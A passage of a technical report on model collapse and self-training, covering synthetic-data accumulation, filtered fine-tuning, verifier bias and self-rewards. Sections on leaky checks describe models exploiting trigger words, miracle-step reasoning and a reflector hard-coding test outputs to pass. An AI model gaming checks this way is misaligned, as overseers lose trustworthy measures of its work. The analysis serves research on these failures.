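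A loss of 1.82 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 16%. The probability falls to about 5% at a loss of 2.91 and about 0.005% at 9.85. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. The other rows used 1.0, which samples from the model's own probabilities, while 0.3 strongly favours the most likely tokens. The lower temperature did far more damage when new data replaced the old, but almost none when data accumulated.

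Accumulated data also gave each model more text and more training steps, which probably explains why its loss fell. To test whether quantity alone prevented collapse, Gerstgrasser and colleagues grew a fully synthetic training set at the same rate. The 9-million-parameter model's loss still rose, to 2.18 by round 4.

Linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, shows why the original data matter. Noise in the real data causes an error e₁ in the first fit, and new noise in each later round causes another error (e₂, e₃ and so on). If each dataset replaces the previous one, these errors add up, so the third fit is off by e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

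If every dataset stays, the third fit is an average over three datasets. Fitted alone, the real data would be off by e₁ and the second dataset by e₁ + e₂. The second model averaged those two, so its error was e₁ + e₂/2, and the third dataset adds e₃ to that. Averaging all three gives

e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3

The noise from round i thus counts only 1/i as much. Since the errors are independent and equally large on average, their squares add up, and the expected squared error after n rounds is

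[σ²d/(T − d − 1)] · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of input variables and T the number of examples per round. The part in square brackets is the error of the first fit. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the error can grow by at most 64% however many rounds follow. The next table gives the error as a multiple of the first fit's error.

| Rounds | Replacing, same size | Replacing, growing size | Adding |
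|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Adding data limits new errors but does not correct old ones. In the formula, the first error, e₁, keeps its full weight in every round because all the later datasets copy it.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, extended the comparison to fine-tuning. They trained Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on instructions and answers, generating about 12,500 new examples per round. Over ten rounds, replacing the data raised the error on real examples, while adding to it kept the error stable. For the bell curve, they proved that if every round's data stay in the pool, the expected variance settles at

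σ² · sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

With n = 100, this is 98.4% of the original variance.

Training on an ever-growing pool takes more and more compute, so the researchers also tried drawing a fixed-size sample from it each round. The error was higher than with the whole pool but lower than when new data replaced the old, and it typically levelled off.

Rare features can disappear even when the average stays stable. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained an image model on photographs of faces, its error rose slowly even with accumulated data. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph that contained them, so it had only become less likely to generate them on its own.

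### Why a small synthetic share can still do harm

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It shows that even one synthetic example per thousand can eventually stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

In a simplified version of their regression setting, a share p of the training examples comes from a model whose fitted line differs from the true one by a fixed amount Δ. With unlimited data, the new fit is off by pΔ, so its squared error can't fall below p²Δ². More data reduces the error from noise but not this part, as long as the synthetic share stays the same.

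The floor may be very low. If p is 1% and Δ is 1, the floor is 0.0001. With 100 input variables and a noise variance of 1, the ordinary error from noise falls to that level only after about a million examples. With one synthetic example per thousand, reaching the floor takes about 100 million examples. A tiny synthetic share matters in principle, but mainly to developers with enough data to approach the floor.

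The two results rest on different assumptions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues hold the amount of data per round fixed, increase the number of rounds, and ask whether the error grows without limit. Their first model has error only from noise, so more real data at the start would bring it closer to the truth and improve all later rounds. Dohmatob and colleagues consider a single training run and increase the amount of data while holding the error in the synthetic data constant. Both findings can hold, because an error can stay bounded over many rounds and still stop falling as the dataset grows.

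When a model has a systematic fault, a constant gap is the more realistic assumption for self-training, because drawing more answers from the same model gives a more exact picture of its habits, including the bad ones. A larger model isn't a reliable solution either. Dohmatob and colleagues found that larger models can make the effect worse, although beyond a certain size they may reduce it without removing it.

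### What counts as collapse

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 28 studies and found eight definitions. Three concern average error, which may rise at all, rise catastrophically or grow without limit. Four concern the distribution of the output, which may lose its spread, its rare cases or whole categories, or include things the original data never contained. The eighth is a change in how much a model gains from more data.

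Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph because they define collapse differently. When Alemohammad and colleagues kept the original photographs of faces and added synthetic ones, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They concluded that keeping a fixed set of real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same curve that accumulating data had prevented collapse, because the error stopped growing.

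The definition of collapse can also shift within a single paper. Shumailov and colleagues first describe collapse as the loss of rare cases and variance, then prove that the distance between the fitted and the original bell curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this growth comes entirely from drift in the mean, not from the shrinking variance. The growth also depends on the estimator. With maximum likelihood, the variance shrinks quickly enough to stop the drift, and the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds σ².

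Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the most alarming studies rest on unrealistic conditions. In practice, developers keep existing data after training a model, and over time they use more data, better filters and more computing power. The researchers therefore expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error. They calculate that the time until only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety, so at the scale of the web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing this kind of collapse.

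That calculation is a poor guide to rare cases, which disappear long before everything else. A word that occurs once has about a one-in-three chance of vanishing in the first round, even if the sample contains a trillion words. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that losing rare data is a real threat that harms some groups disproportionately. Shumailov and colleagues share this concern, warning that rare events often matter to marginalised groups.

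Critics of the more optimistic view can reply that a plateau is not a full recovery. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) calls collapse merely "mitigated" if later models settle at a level worse than the first. Xu and colleagues object that average error can misrepresent what happens in a typical chain. In one version of the bell-curve example, the average squared error of the variance grows without limit, even though the variance approaches zero in almost every chain. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their list of realistic conditions could be wrong or leave out important settings other than pre-training.

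Replacing all the data is implausible for the web, but it can happen in self-training, where developers choose what goes into each round. Singh and colleagues, for example, left out human solutions. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) describes a result by Bertrand and colleagues that repeated fine-tuning need not cause collapse if the share of synthetic data is low enough. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this result requires each model to continue from the previous one's weights, which developers don't do when pre-training frontier models. Fine-tuning often does work that way, so the result may apply better to self-training than to pre-training.

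### Mixtures and networks of models

Researchers now study how much synthetic text to include in pre-training data, and which kind. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared natural web text with two kinds of generated text. With a large data budget, a mixture of one third rephrased web text and two thirds natural text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than natural text alone. Training only on textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch gave worse results on many kinds of text. Rephrasing keeps much of the content of a human source, which may explain the difference. The study covered a single round of training, so it doesn't show what would happen if the new models wrote the next dataset. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a recipe for training language models entirely on synthetic data.

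The best mixture also depends on how much real data is available. Kazdan and colleagues found that a small amount of synthetic data can reduce error when real data is scarce, but that any amount increases error when real data is plentiful. Synthetic data can fill gaps in the real data, and larger samples have fewer of them.

Models also learn from each other's output on the web. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, describe this as a network with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first's output. Sources of natural data and models that never update have no incoming arrows, and they count both as stable sources. They define collapse as a much larger error than training on the same amount of natural data would give, and prove that collapse depends on how the models are connected.

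In one of their examples, a model learns only from itself and collapses. A second model learns from the first and from a stable source, and it collapses too, because the stable source can't cancel the errors that keep coming from the first model. A third trains only on another model's output but doesn't collapse, because that model learns from stable sources. Under this theory, purely synthetic training data is therefore safe if it ultimately comes from stable sources. Their proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models, and their experiments use small image datasets, so it is less certain that the theory applies to language models.

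For the methods in this report's earlier sections, the rule would predict collapse if the agent and the reflector trained only on each other's unchecked output. A frozen reflector would count as a stable source, but it could still be wrong and pass its faults to the agent. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studied a network in which every model learns from all the others, and the results suggest that sharing data can improve the models while making them more alike.

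### Drift toward the learner's own assumptions

Bias can also grow through iterated learning, in which each learner studies examples from the previous learner and then produces examples for the next. Cognitive scientists use this process to study how languages and customs change as people pass them on. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning with Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses learners that combine the examples they see with a prior, their expectations before seeing any. If each learner picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability given the examples and the prior, the learners' hypotheses eventually reflect the prior, whatever the first examples were.

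Suppose a learner's prior carries the same weight as ten earlier answers, eight of which show a certain habit. If the learner then studies ten answers, five of which show the habit, it has in effect seen 13 cases in 20 answers, so the expected rate in its own output is 65%. If a second learner with the same prior studies ten answers from the first, the expected rate rises to 72.5%, and it approaches 80% over further rounds. With 990 answers per round instead of ten, the rate would rise from 50% to only 50.3% and then 50.6%. Larger datasets slow the drift, but the rate still approaches 80%.

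Learners that always choose the most probable hypothesis can exaggerate a weak preference. For example, suppose a learner considers rule A 60% likely and rule B 40% likely, then sees a single example. Each rule produces examples of its own type 55% of the time. Even an example that points to B leaves A ahead, because 0.6 × 0.45 is 0.27 and 0.4 × 0.55 is 0.22. Every learner in the chain therefore adopts A, even though each started out considering it only 60% likely. Low-temperature sampling in language models is roughly equivalent, since it also favours the most likely answer.

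Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. The theory's predictions matched their experiments with several models, in which subtle biases grew as the models passed information along. The researchers also argue that selection between rounds can steer the process in a desired direction.

Unlike sampling error, iterated learning shifts outputs in a consistent direction, toward the model's prior. This isn't always harmful. A chain that begins with careless human arithmetic could become more accurate if the prior favours correct answers, though one that begins with balanced examples could lose that balance if the prior favours a stereotype.

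The comparison with self-training is limited because a model that trains on its own samples starts with data that already match its habits. If the learner in the example starts with the habit in 80% of its data, the expected rate stays at 80%. Further growth requires another cause, such as low-temperature sampling, a selection step that favours the habit, or a training procedure with its own bias. The theory therefore predicts the clearest drift where model output gradually replaces human data.

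### One or two rounds of filtered fine-tuning

Most of these results concern many rounds without selection, while Re-ReST ran for one round with a check. In one round, sampling error hardly changes how often a common habit appears. If a habit occurs 60% of the time, its share in a set of 10,000 independent answers typically differs from 60% by about half a percentage point.

With only three attempts per task, however, a method that the agent uses one time in ten will usually be missing from the samples for an individual task. It may still appear in the answers to similar tasks, but an unusual solution to an unusual task can be lost in the first round. Filtering can't recover that solution, though a reflector might if it writes one that the agent rarely samples.

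One round can also cause other kinds of damage. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a model of molecular shapes, replacing its training data with its own output each round, most of the decline came in the first round of synthetic training. Strong selection also acts quickly. With λ = 0.7, the bell curve loses 30% of its variance each round.

Developers can limit the drift by keeping human examples in the training set, as Gulcehre and colleagues did. Restarting from the original model each round, as Singh and colleagues did, prevents changes to the weights from piling up, but it doesn't stop faults from passing through the data, and every round starts with the same assumptions. An outside check makes a more fundamental difference because it can add information about the right answers, which the theory of unchecked loops assumes doesn't happen after the first round.

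## What does an outside check change?

Without an outside check, a model's habits drift at random or toward whatever the training procedure favours. An outside check determines which outputs the next model trains on, so it also shifts those habits in a consistent direction. It removes the faults it catches, but it also spreads any habit that helps an answer pass.

### How a filter moves a habit

Suppose a share h of a model's answers shows some habit, such as a coding style or a risky shortcut. Answers with the habit pass the check at rate a, and answers without it pass at rate b. Out of all the answers, the filter keeps a fraction h·a with the habit and (1 − h)·b without it. If the next model copies the proportions in the kept set, the habit's new share, h′, follows from

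h′/(1 − h′) = [h/(1 − h)] · (a/b)

The habit's odds are h/(1 − h), so a share of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Each round multiplies the odds by a/b, the ratio of the two pass rates, so t rounds multiply them by (a/b)ᵗ. The table starts with the habit in 30% of answers.

| Pass rate with the habit | Pass rate without it | Share after one round | Share after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 34% | 73% |
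| 51% | 50% | 30% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 50% | 26% | 4% |

The effect of an outside check on a habit depends only on the ratio between the pass rates of samples with the habit and samples without it. A strict check with pass rates of 6% and 5% changes the habit's frequency as fast as a lenient one with rates of 60% and 50%. If the pass rates are equal, the frequency stays the same on average.

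The calculation assumes that each model reproduces its training data's proportions exactly and that pass rates never change. The second assumption is less realistic. If the tasks stay the same and the check always gives the same result for the same answer, a perfectly fitted model writes only passing answers after one round. Both pass rates are then 100%, and the habit's frequency stops changing. Ten rounds of steady drift would require new tasks of similar difficulty each round, or a check with some randomness.

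Pooling passing answers from different tasks can also change how common a habit is, even if the habit doesn't affect whether an answer passes. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a pass rate of 90% and the habit in half of the answers. The other half are hard, with a pass rate of 10% and the habit in a tenth of the answers. The habit appears in 30% of all answers but 46% of the kept ones, because most of the kept answers come from easy tasks. A model that learned each task's proportions separately would show the habit as often as before, but a real model might carry it over to hard tasks. Keeping the same number of passing answers from each task prevents this, except where a task has none.

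### How good the check has to be

A wrong answer can be treated as a habit too, so the same odds show when an imperfect check is good enough. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, consider a generator that labels examples and gets a share p of them wrong. The check keeps right labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Filtering multiplies the odds of a wrong label by ψ/φ, so right labels form the majority of the kept set whenever p is below

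p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

In a simple two-class problem with unlimited data, a new model trained on the kept labels provably reaches 100% accuracy if p, the share of labels that are wrong before the check, is below the breakdown point, and 0% if p is above it. The breakdown point is 50% without a check and 75% with a check that keeps 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones.

Self-training is more sensitive to wrong labels than this theorem suggests. The new model in the proof is a linear classifier, which fits one dividing line to all the data, so it can learn the right line even when a minority of the labels are wrong. A language model can learn the wrong labels too. If the generator in the example is wrong 60% of the time, a third of the kept labels are still wrong, and a model that copies its training data would be wrong just as often.

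Feng and colleagues also tested imperfect checks on a harder task. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra. Its first choice was within 1% of the true values for 20.2% of matrices, but for 60.4%, at least one of its top 50 candidates was that accurate. Selecting the candidate with the highest probability under the model did not help, giving an accurate answer for only 19.2% of matrices.

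The researchers then trained new models on the first model's predictions. Even with 10 million unfiltered predictions, 50 times the original training set, a new model did worse than the first. Filtering the predictions with a perfect check nearly doubled accuracy. With noisy checks, the new model overtook the first at a breakdown point of about 0.65, equivalent to keeping every right prediction and about 54% of the wrong ones.

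A stronger model is not always a better check. In a news summarisation test, Feng and colleagues filtered Llama-2's summaries by the probability Llama-3 assigned them. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections were about as useful as a random sample. Selecting summaries by their word overlap with human-written ones worked best. Training on the top 12.5% of generated summaries by this measure produced a better model than training on the full set of human summaries.

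*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) extends the theory to filters that select examples by difficulty. With an excellent filter, keeping easy examples gives the lowest error if the generator is weak, while keeping hard ones does if the generator is also excellent. A pass-or-fail filter already favours easy tasks, so this bias may do little harm to a weak agent but more harm as the agent improves. The proof covers linear classifiers, so it is only suggestive for agents.

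### Repeated rounds pull the model toward the checker

A check can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse this case with linear regression, where each output follows

y = xᵀθ* + ξ

Here x is a list of input values, θ* is the list of their true weights, and ξ is random noise. The first model estimates the weights from real data. In each later round, the current model generates outputs, and a new model fits only those that pass the check.

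The check, or verifier, compares each output with a prediction from its own weights, θ_c, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". It accepts an output if

|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input, σ_c allows for noise, and r sets how far the true weights might lie from θ_c. A smaller r makes the check stricter. The model receives only the verdict, never θ_c or r. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the check's bias.

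Filtering a model's outputs with an outside check reduces variance but can add bias. A first model trained on little real data may be far off by chance, and removing outputs far from the check's predictions moves the next model back toward them. But if those predictions are centred in the wrong place, the same filtering adds a systematic error.

The one-dimensional version, which estimates a single average, shows the trade-off. Suppose the values have a standard deviation of 1 and the check accepts anything within 1 of its centre. An average of 100 real values has an expected squared error of 0.01. If the check's centre is exactly right, one round with plenty of samples cuts this error by more than 90%. If the centre is off by δ, the round adds a squared error of about 0.5δ², so it helps only when δ is below about 0.13. Starting from 10,000 real values, it helps only when δ is below about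 0.013, so a better starting model needs a more accurate check.

Over many rounds, the check's centre takes over. Yi and colleagues prove that

E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + noise

where θₖ is the model after k rounds and ρ is a constant below 1. The noise term shrinks to zero if the number of accepted samples per round keeps growing. The model then converges to θ_c, whatever the truth is. A stricter check speeds this up without changing the destination.

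For example, let the true average be 0.6, the first estimate 1 and the check's centre 0. With unlimited samples, the estimate moves to 0.28 after one round, 0.08 after two, and eventually 0. The error falls from 0.40 to 0.32, then rises to 0.52 and finally to 0.60. Developers would report an improvement if they stopped after one round, but continuing would leave the model worse than it was at the start.

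A one-sided check, which rejects values above a limit but accepts anything below it, has no centre to converge to, and the proof shows that the estimate falls without bound. A text filter that rejects short answers but never long ones could similarly make answers longer until something outside the filter stopped the growth.

### Tests on digits and summaries

In simulations with eight weights, 100 real examples and 800 generated ones, one filtered round reduced the error when the check's bias was small and increased it when the bias was large. Over 60 rounds with a biased check, the model ended at the check's centre instead of the truth, as the theorem predicts.

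Yi and colleagues next trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000. A second network, which had learned to tell real digits from generated ones, scored the model's output. The top 10% for each digit became the next training set. Selecting within each digit kept the easiest digits from dominating that set.

After 40 rounds, the best model reached a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. FID measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better. Without the filter, quality fell severely. The filter supplied much of the missing information, since the strongest version of the second network had trained on all 60,000 images. With weaker versions, quality plateaued early or declined. When the image model itself started with all 60,000 images, filtering prevented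 collapse but did not improve FID.

In longer runs, another measure showed the reversal that the theory predicts. This loss, which reflects how well the model accounts for unseen real digits, fell for the first 10 to 15 rounds, then rose, ending near 111, compared with 92.12 for the model trained on all the real images. FID kept improving in these later rounds. The check rewarded images that looked real, so they became sharper while the model's coverage of real handwriting got worse.

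For text, the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, on an eighth of a news summarisation dataset. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and the filter kept the eighth of the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores on the test set rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, whereas without filtering they fluctuated around the starting level. The same word-overlap measure was used to select the summaries and grade the test. It ignores word order, so "the bank bought the firm" and "the firm bought the bank" get the same score, and the rise doesn't show that the summaries became more accurate.

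### Preferences and the loss of diversity

Many filters rank outputs instead of passing or failing them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, modelled people who see K outputs from an image generator and keep one. An output x with score r(x) has a chance of selection proportional to e^r(x). When K is large, the next model's probabilities are

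pₜ₊₁(x) ∝ pₜ(x) · e^r(x)

This is the odds calculation again, with e^r(x) in place of the pass rate. If one output scores 0.1 below another, its odds relative to the other fall by about 10% each round, and by a factor of about 150 after 50 rounds. The change is slower with a smaller K, because no output's probability can grow more than K-fold in one round.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average score rises to the highest level the first model could reach and that the variation in scores disappears. Only outputs tied for the top score remain, in their original proportions relative to one another. A pass-or-fail check therefore preserves more variety than a ranking. All passing answers tie, so an unusual correct solution can survive, whereas a ranking can eliminate it over a trivial difference in score.

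The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and the filter kept 2,500 based on a score. When the score was the probability that an image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In a second experiment, the score was a classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. The classes' shares of the output still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

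Mixing in real photographs, so that about a third of the training data was synthetic, kept the classes roughly equal, and the average score still rose. Real data may protect less well against deliberate manipulation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data failed to defend a model against malicious selection.

### Faults that an answer check lets through

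Whether a check has made a mistake depends on what its designers wanted it to reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response and a false negative as the rejection of a correct one. A right answer from flawed reasoning counts as a false positive only if the designers meant the reward to reflect the reasoning.

In mathematics, models often reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions step by step. They found this problem across different models, datasets and sampling methods, and drawing more samples didn't solve it. They warn that a self-trained model may appear to learn correct reasoning when it has only learned to reach correct answers.

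In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted these flaws into six types. One is numerical coincidence, such as simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. Another is an error that happens not to matter, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|. In a "miracle step", the right result appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it.

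The test of leading models used 32 questions on which every right answer from a small model had involved flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. This selection makes the rates higher than they would be on ordinary questions.

A broader test used problems from the 2024 AIME competition. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only with rewards for correct answers produced at least one fully valid solution to 26.7% of the problems in 1,024 attempts. Checking only final answers would have made this figure 31.2 percentage points higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reasoning, and its grades closely matched those of human experts.

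Memory may explain many of the miracle steps. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its top 64 guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. This matters for self-training because a filter on final answers can favour recall over reasoning. If recalling a memorised answer always passes and an attempt to derive the answer passes one time in five, the filter multiplies the odds of recall by five.

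A check on the reasoning can reverse this preference. Mang and colleagues trained a second model with a reward that scored each solution against problem-specific criteria. This model produced 50 miracle steps, compared with 175 for the model rewarded only for answers, and the share of AIME problems with a valid solution rose to 62.6%. But harmless slips increased from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria, so the improvement drew on a stronger model's knowledge.

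These figures compare two trained models, so they don't show that rewarding answers made the starting model's reasoning worse. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tracked reasoning during training and found that rewarding answers wasn't enough to make the reasoning verifiable or ensure that it influenced the answer. Fine-tuning first on a small set of good reasoning examples substantially improved both.

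Tests of code also have gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks, in which the tests for 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Such errors don't average out, because the same wrong program passes every time. Yet the share of rewarded wrong programs stayed flat during training, and the model still improved. A gap in the tests does little damage if the model rarely produces programs that exploit it, or if exploiting it adds little reward.

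When a model finds an easily exploited gap in the check, the damage can be severe. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models by reinforcement learning on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately added errors to the check. Random errors slowed learning but hardly affected the final result. A rule that wrongly rejected answers in a particular format had the same effect, since the model learned to avoid that format.

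Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. When the check passed any answer containing the trigger word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word. Its reasoning stayed mostly correct, but it stopped improving too early. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The initial error rate didn't predict the outcome, because a trigger can start out rare and spread quickly. For example, if one answer in a thousand contains a trigger and always passes, while other answers pass 5% of the time, 89% of answers will contain the trigger after three rounds of filtering at those rates.

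The CIFAR-10 experiment shows how hard it is to be sure that other traits, such as variable names or tone, have no connection to the score. For a language model, it is safer to measure pass rates with and without the trait before training.

### The same check on two kinds of candidates

A filter can choose only among the answers it receives, so the source of those answers also matters. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) assumes a check that is never wrong about the model's own answers. In each round, the model makes several attempts at every task, and the correct ones join the training set. Tasks with no correct attempt go to a second source, which needs to solve only a share β of them. Its answers join the training set unchecked, with a small weight.

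They prove that the model's error on the training tasks can fall below any chosen level ε. If the added answers have a total weight of ε, the number of rounds required is at most about

[ln(2/ε) + 2]/β + 1

With β at 10% and ε at 5%, this is 58 rounds. The theorem doesn't cover new tasks, nor does it cover the variety of answers, since one right answer per task is enough. It requires the second source to keep solving a share β of the remaining tasks, however hard they are.

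An untrained reflector could play this role. The one in Re-ReST solved about a tenth of the HotpotQA questions that the agent had failed three times, so β would start near 10% and then drop, because the questions left over would be harder. Amin and colleagues expect a similar drop when people answer the remaining tasks from scratch. They argue that an improving model helps by supplying better drafts to rewrite. That favours corrections over fresh samples, provided the reflector can use the better drafts.

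Their experiments ran for five rounds with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The second source was the original model, which made a fixed number of extra attempts at whichever tasks it received. The table gives percentages. "Training" is the share of training tasks that the model solved at least once, in 8 tries for GSM8K's mathematics problems and 32 for MBPP's Python problems.

| Data in each round | GSM8K training | GSM8K test | MBPP training | MBPP test |
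|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.6 | 21.9 | 69.8 | 27.4 |
| Unfiltered samples | 39.3 | 15.3 | 39.6 | 19.4 |
| Filtered samples | 72.8 | 37.1 | 69.0 | 32.0 |
| The same, plus extra answers to failed tasks | 84.3 | 44.6 | 84.0 | 32.8 |
| The same, plus extra answers to random tasks | 78.3 | 42.0 | 74.9 | 33.4 |

On MBPP, filtering alone raised single-try success on the training tasks from 22.7% to 62.6%, but barely changed the share of tasks solved at least once in 32 tries. The filter made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve. Adding extra answers to failed tasks widened the range of tasks it could solve, but improved the test score only on GSM8K. The runs with extra answers also used more samples, and none of those answers were corrections, so the experiment doesn't compare a reflector with further sampling.

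In Re-ReST, the agent's samples and the reflector's corrections pass through the same check but can show different habits. Suppose a habit unrelated to passing appears in 30% of the agent's samples and 60% of the reflector's corrections. If corrections make up a quarter of the training set, roughly as on HotpotQA, the habit appears in 37.5% of the set. If they make up three quarters, as on ALFWorld, it appears in 52.5%. The check doesn't favor the habit in either case, so the increase over the agent's 30% comes entirely from the reflector.

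The agent's own samples and the reflector's corrections can also differ in how many false passes they contribute. If weak tests pass 2% of wrong programs, then 2% of the agent's passing programs are wrong on tasks it solves in half of its attempts, and 66% are wrong on tasks it solves in 1% of its attempts. If the reflector repairs a fifth of the failures on those harder tasks, only 7% of its passing corrections are wrong, so corrections could be the more accurate source.

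Feedback can undo this advantage by making it easier for wrong corrections to pass. In the earlier example, the tests for a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n used the inputs 0, 1 and 4. A reflector given the expected results could write a function that returns the stored answers 0, 1 and 10 for those inputs without adding anything. If feedback raised the rate at which wrong corrections pass from 2% to 20%, 44% of the passing corrections on the hard tasks would be wrong. If feedback shows that an answer to a yes-or-no question was wrong, the reflector can also pass by switching its answer, whatever its reasoning. Developers can reduce the first problem by running every correction on some tests kept out of the feedback. The second requires checking the reasoning or evidence behind the answer.

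## What if the model checks itself during training?

Many tasks have no answer key or unit tests. A model can still train on its own answers if it supplies the reward itself, usually based on how often its answers agree or how confident it is in them. This relies on the assumption that common or confident answers are more likely to be right. When those answers are wrong, training rewards the model for repeating its mistakes.

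### Agreement and confidence as rewards

The best-known internal reward is majority vote. The model answers a question n times, and each answer y earns

r(y) = 1 if the final answer in y is the most common of the n final answers, and 0 otherwise

Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. The updated model votes on the next batch of questions, so the labels change along with the model.

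Confidence rewards don't compare final answers, so they also work for tasks without short answers. If pₜ is the model's probability distribution over possible tokens at position t, and T is the length of the answer, two common versions are

entropy reward = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ)

H is entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. U gives every token the same probability, and KL measures how far the model's distribution is from U. Both rewards are high when the model strongly favours a few tokens at each step.

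Suppose a model is asked eight times to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20. Five samples give 210, which is right, and three leave out the 20 and give 190. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.625, so each right answer scores 0.375 above average and each wrong one 0.625 below. Training then makes 210 more likely and the off-by-one mistake rarer.

Next, the model counts the whole numbers from 5 to 20, including both ends. Five samples subtract 5 from 20 and give 15, while three give the right answer, 16. The rewards are the same as before, but this time training makes the off-by-one mistake more common. A reflector trained with the same vote would receive the three right answers as failed attempts and be rewarded for changing them to 15.

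### What sharpening means

Huang and colleagues use the term sharpening for any process that tilts a model toward answers to which it gives a high score itself. For a question x, a fully sharpened model gives the answer y that maximises

r_self(y | x)

where r_self is a score computed from the starting model alone. The simplest choice is the log-probability of the whole answer.

Sharpening can help because a model that writes one word at a time may miss its most probable answer. Suppose it begins with "First" 60% of the time and "Let" 40% of the time. The most probable continuation after "First" has a probability of 30%, and the most probable one after "Let" has a probability of 90%. Picking the most likely word at each step then produces an answer with a probability of 18%, even though an answer starting with "Let" has a probability of 36%. Training on the model's highest-scoring samples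 can teach it to write the more probable answer directly.

This improves accuracy only if the scores reflect quality. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, tended to assign higher probabilities to its right answers on MATH problems than to its wrong ones. Across seven models and six tasks, Huang and colleagues found that choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning on the chosen samples also improved performance. But in Feng and colleagues' matrix experiment, choosing by the model's own probability didn't help.

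The starting model also has to produce good answers often enough for them to appear among the samples. Huang and colleagues prove that this requirement, called coverage, limits sharpening by fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can get around it by deliberately exploring answers the model rarely gives.

### Why the most common answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved that majority-vote training is a form of sharpening. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer, and let β be the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best possible update changes p to p′, where

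p′/(1 − p′) = [p/(1 − p)] · e^(1/β)

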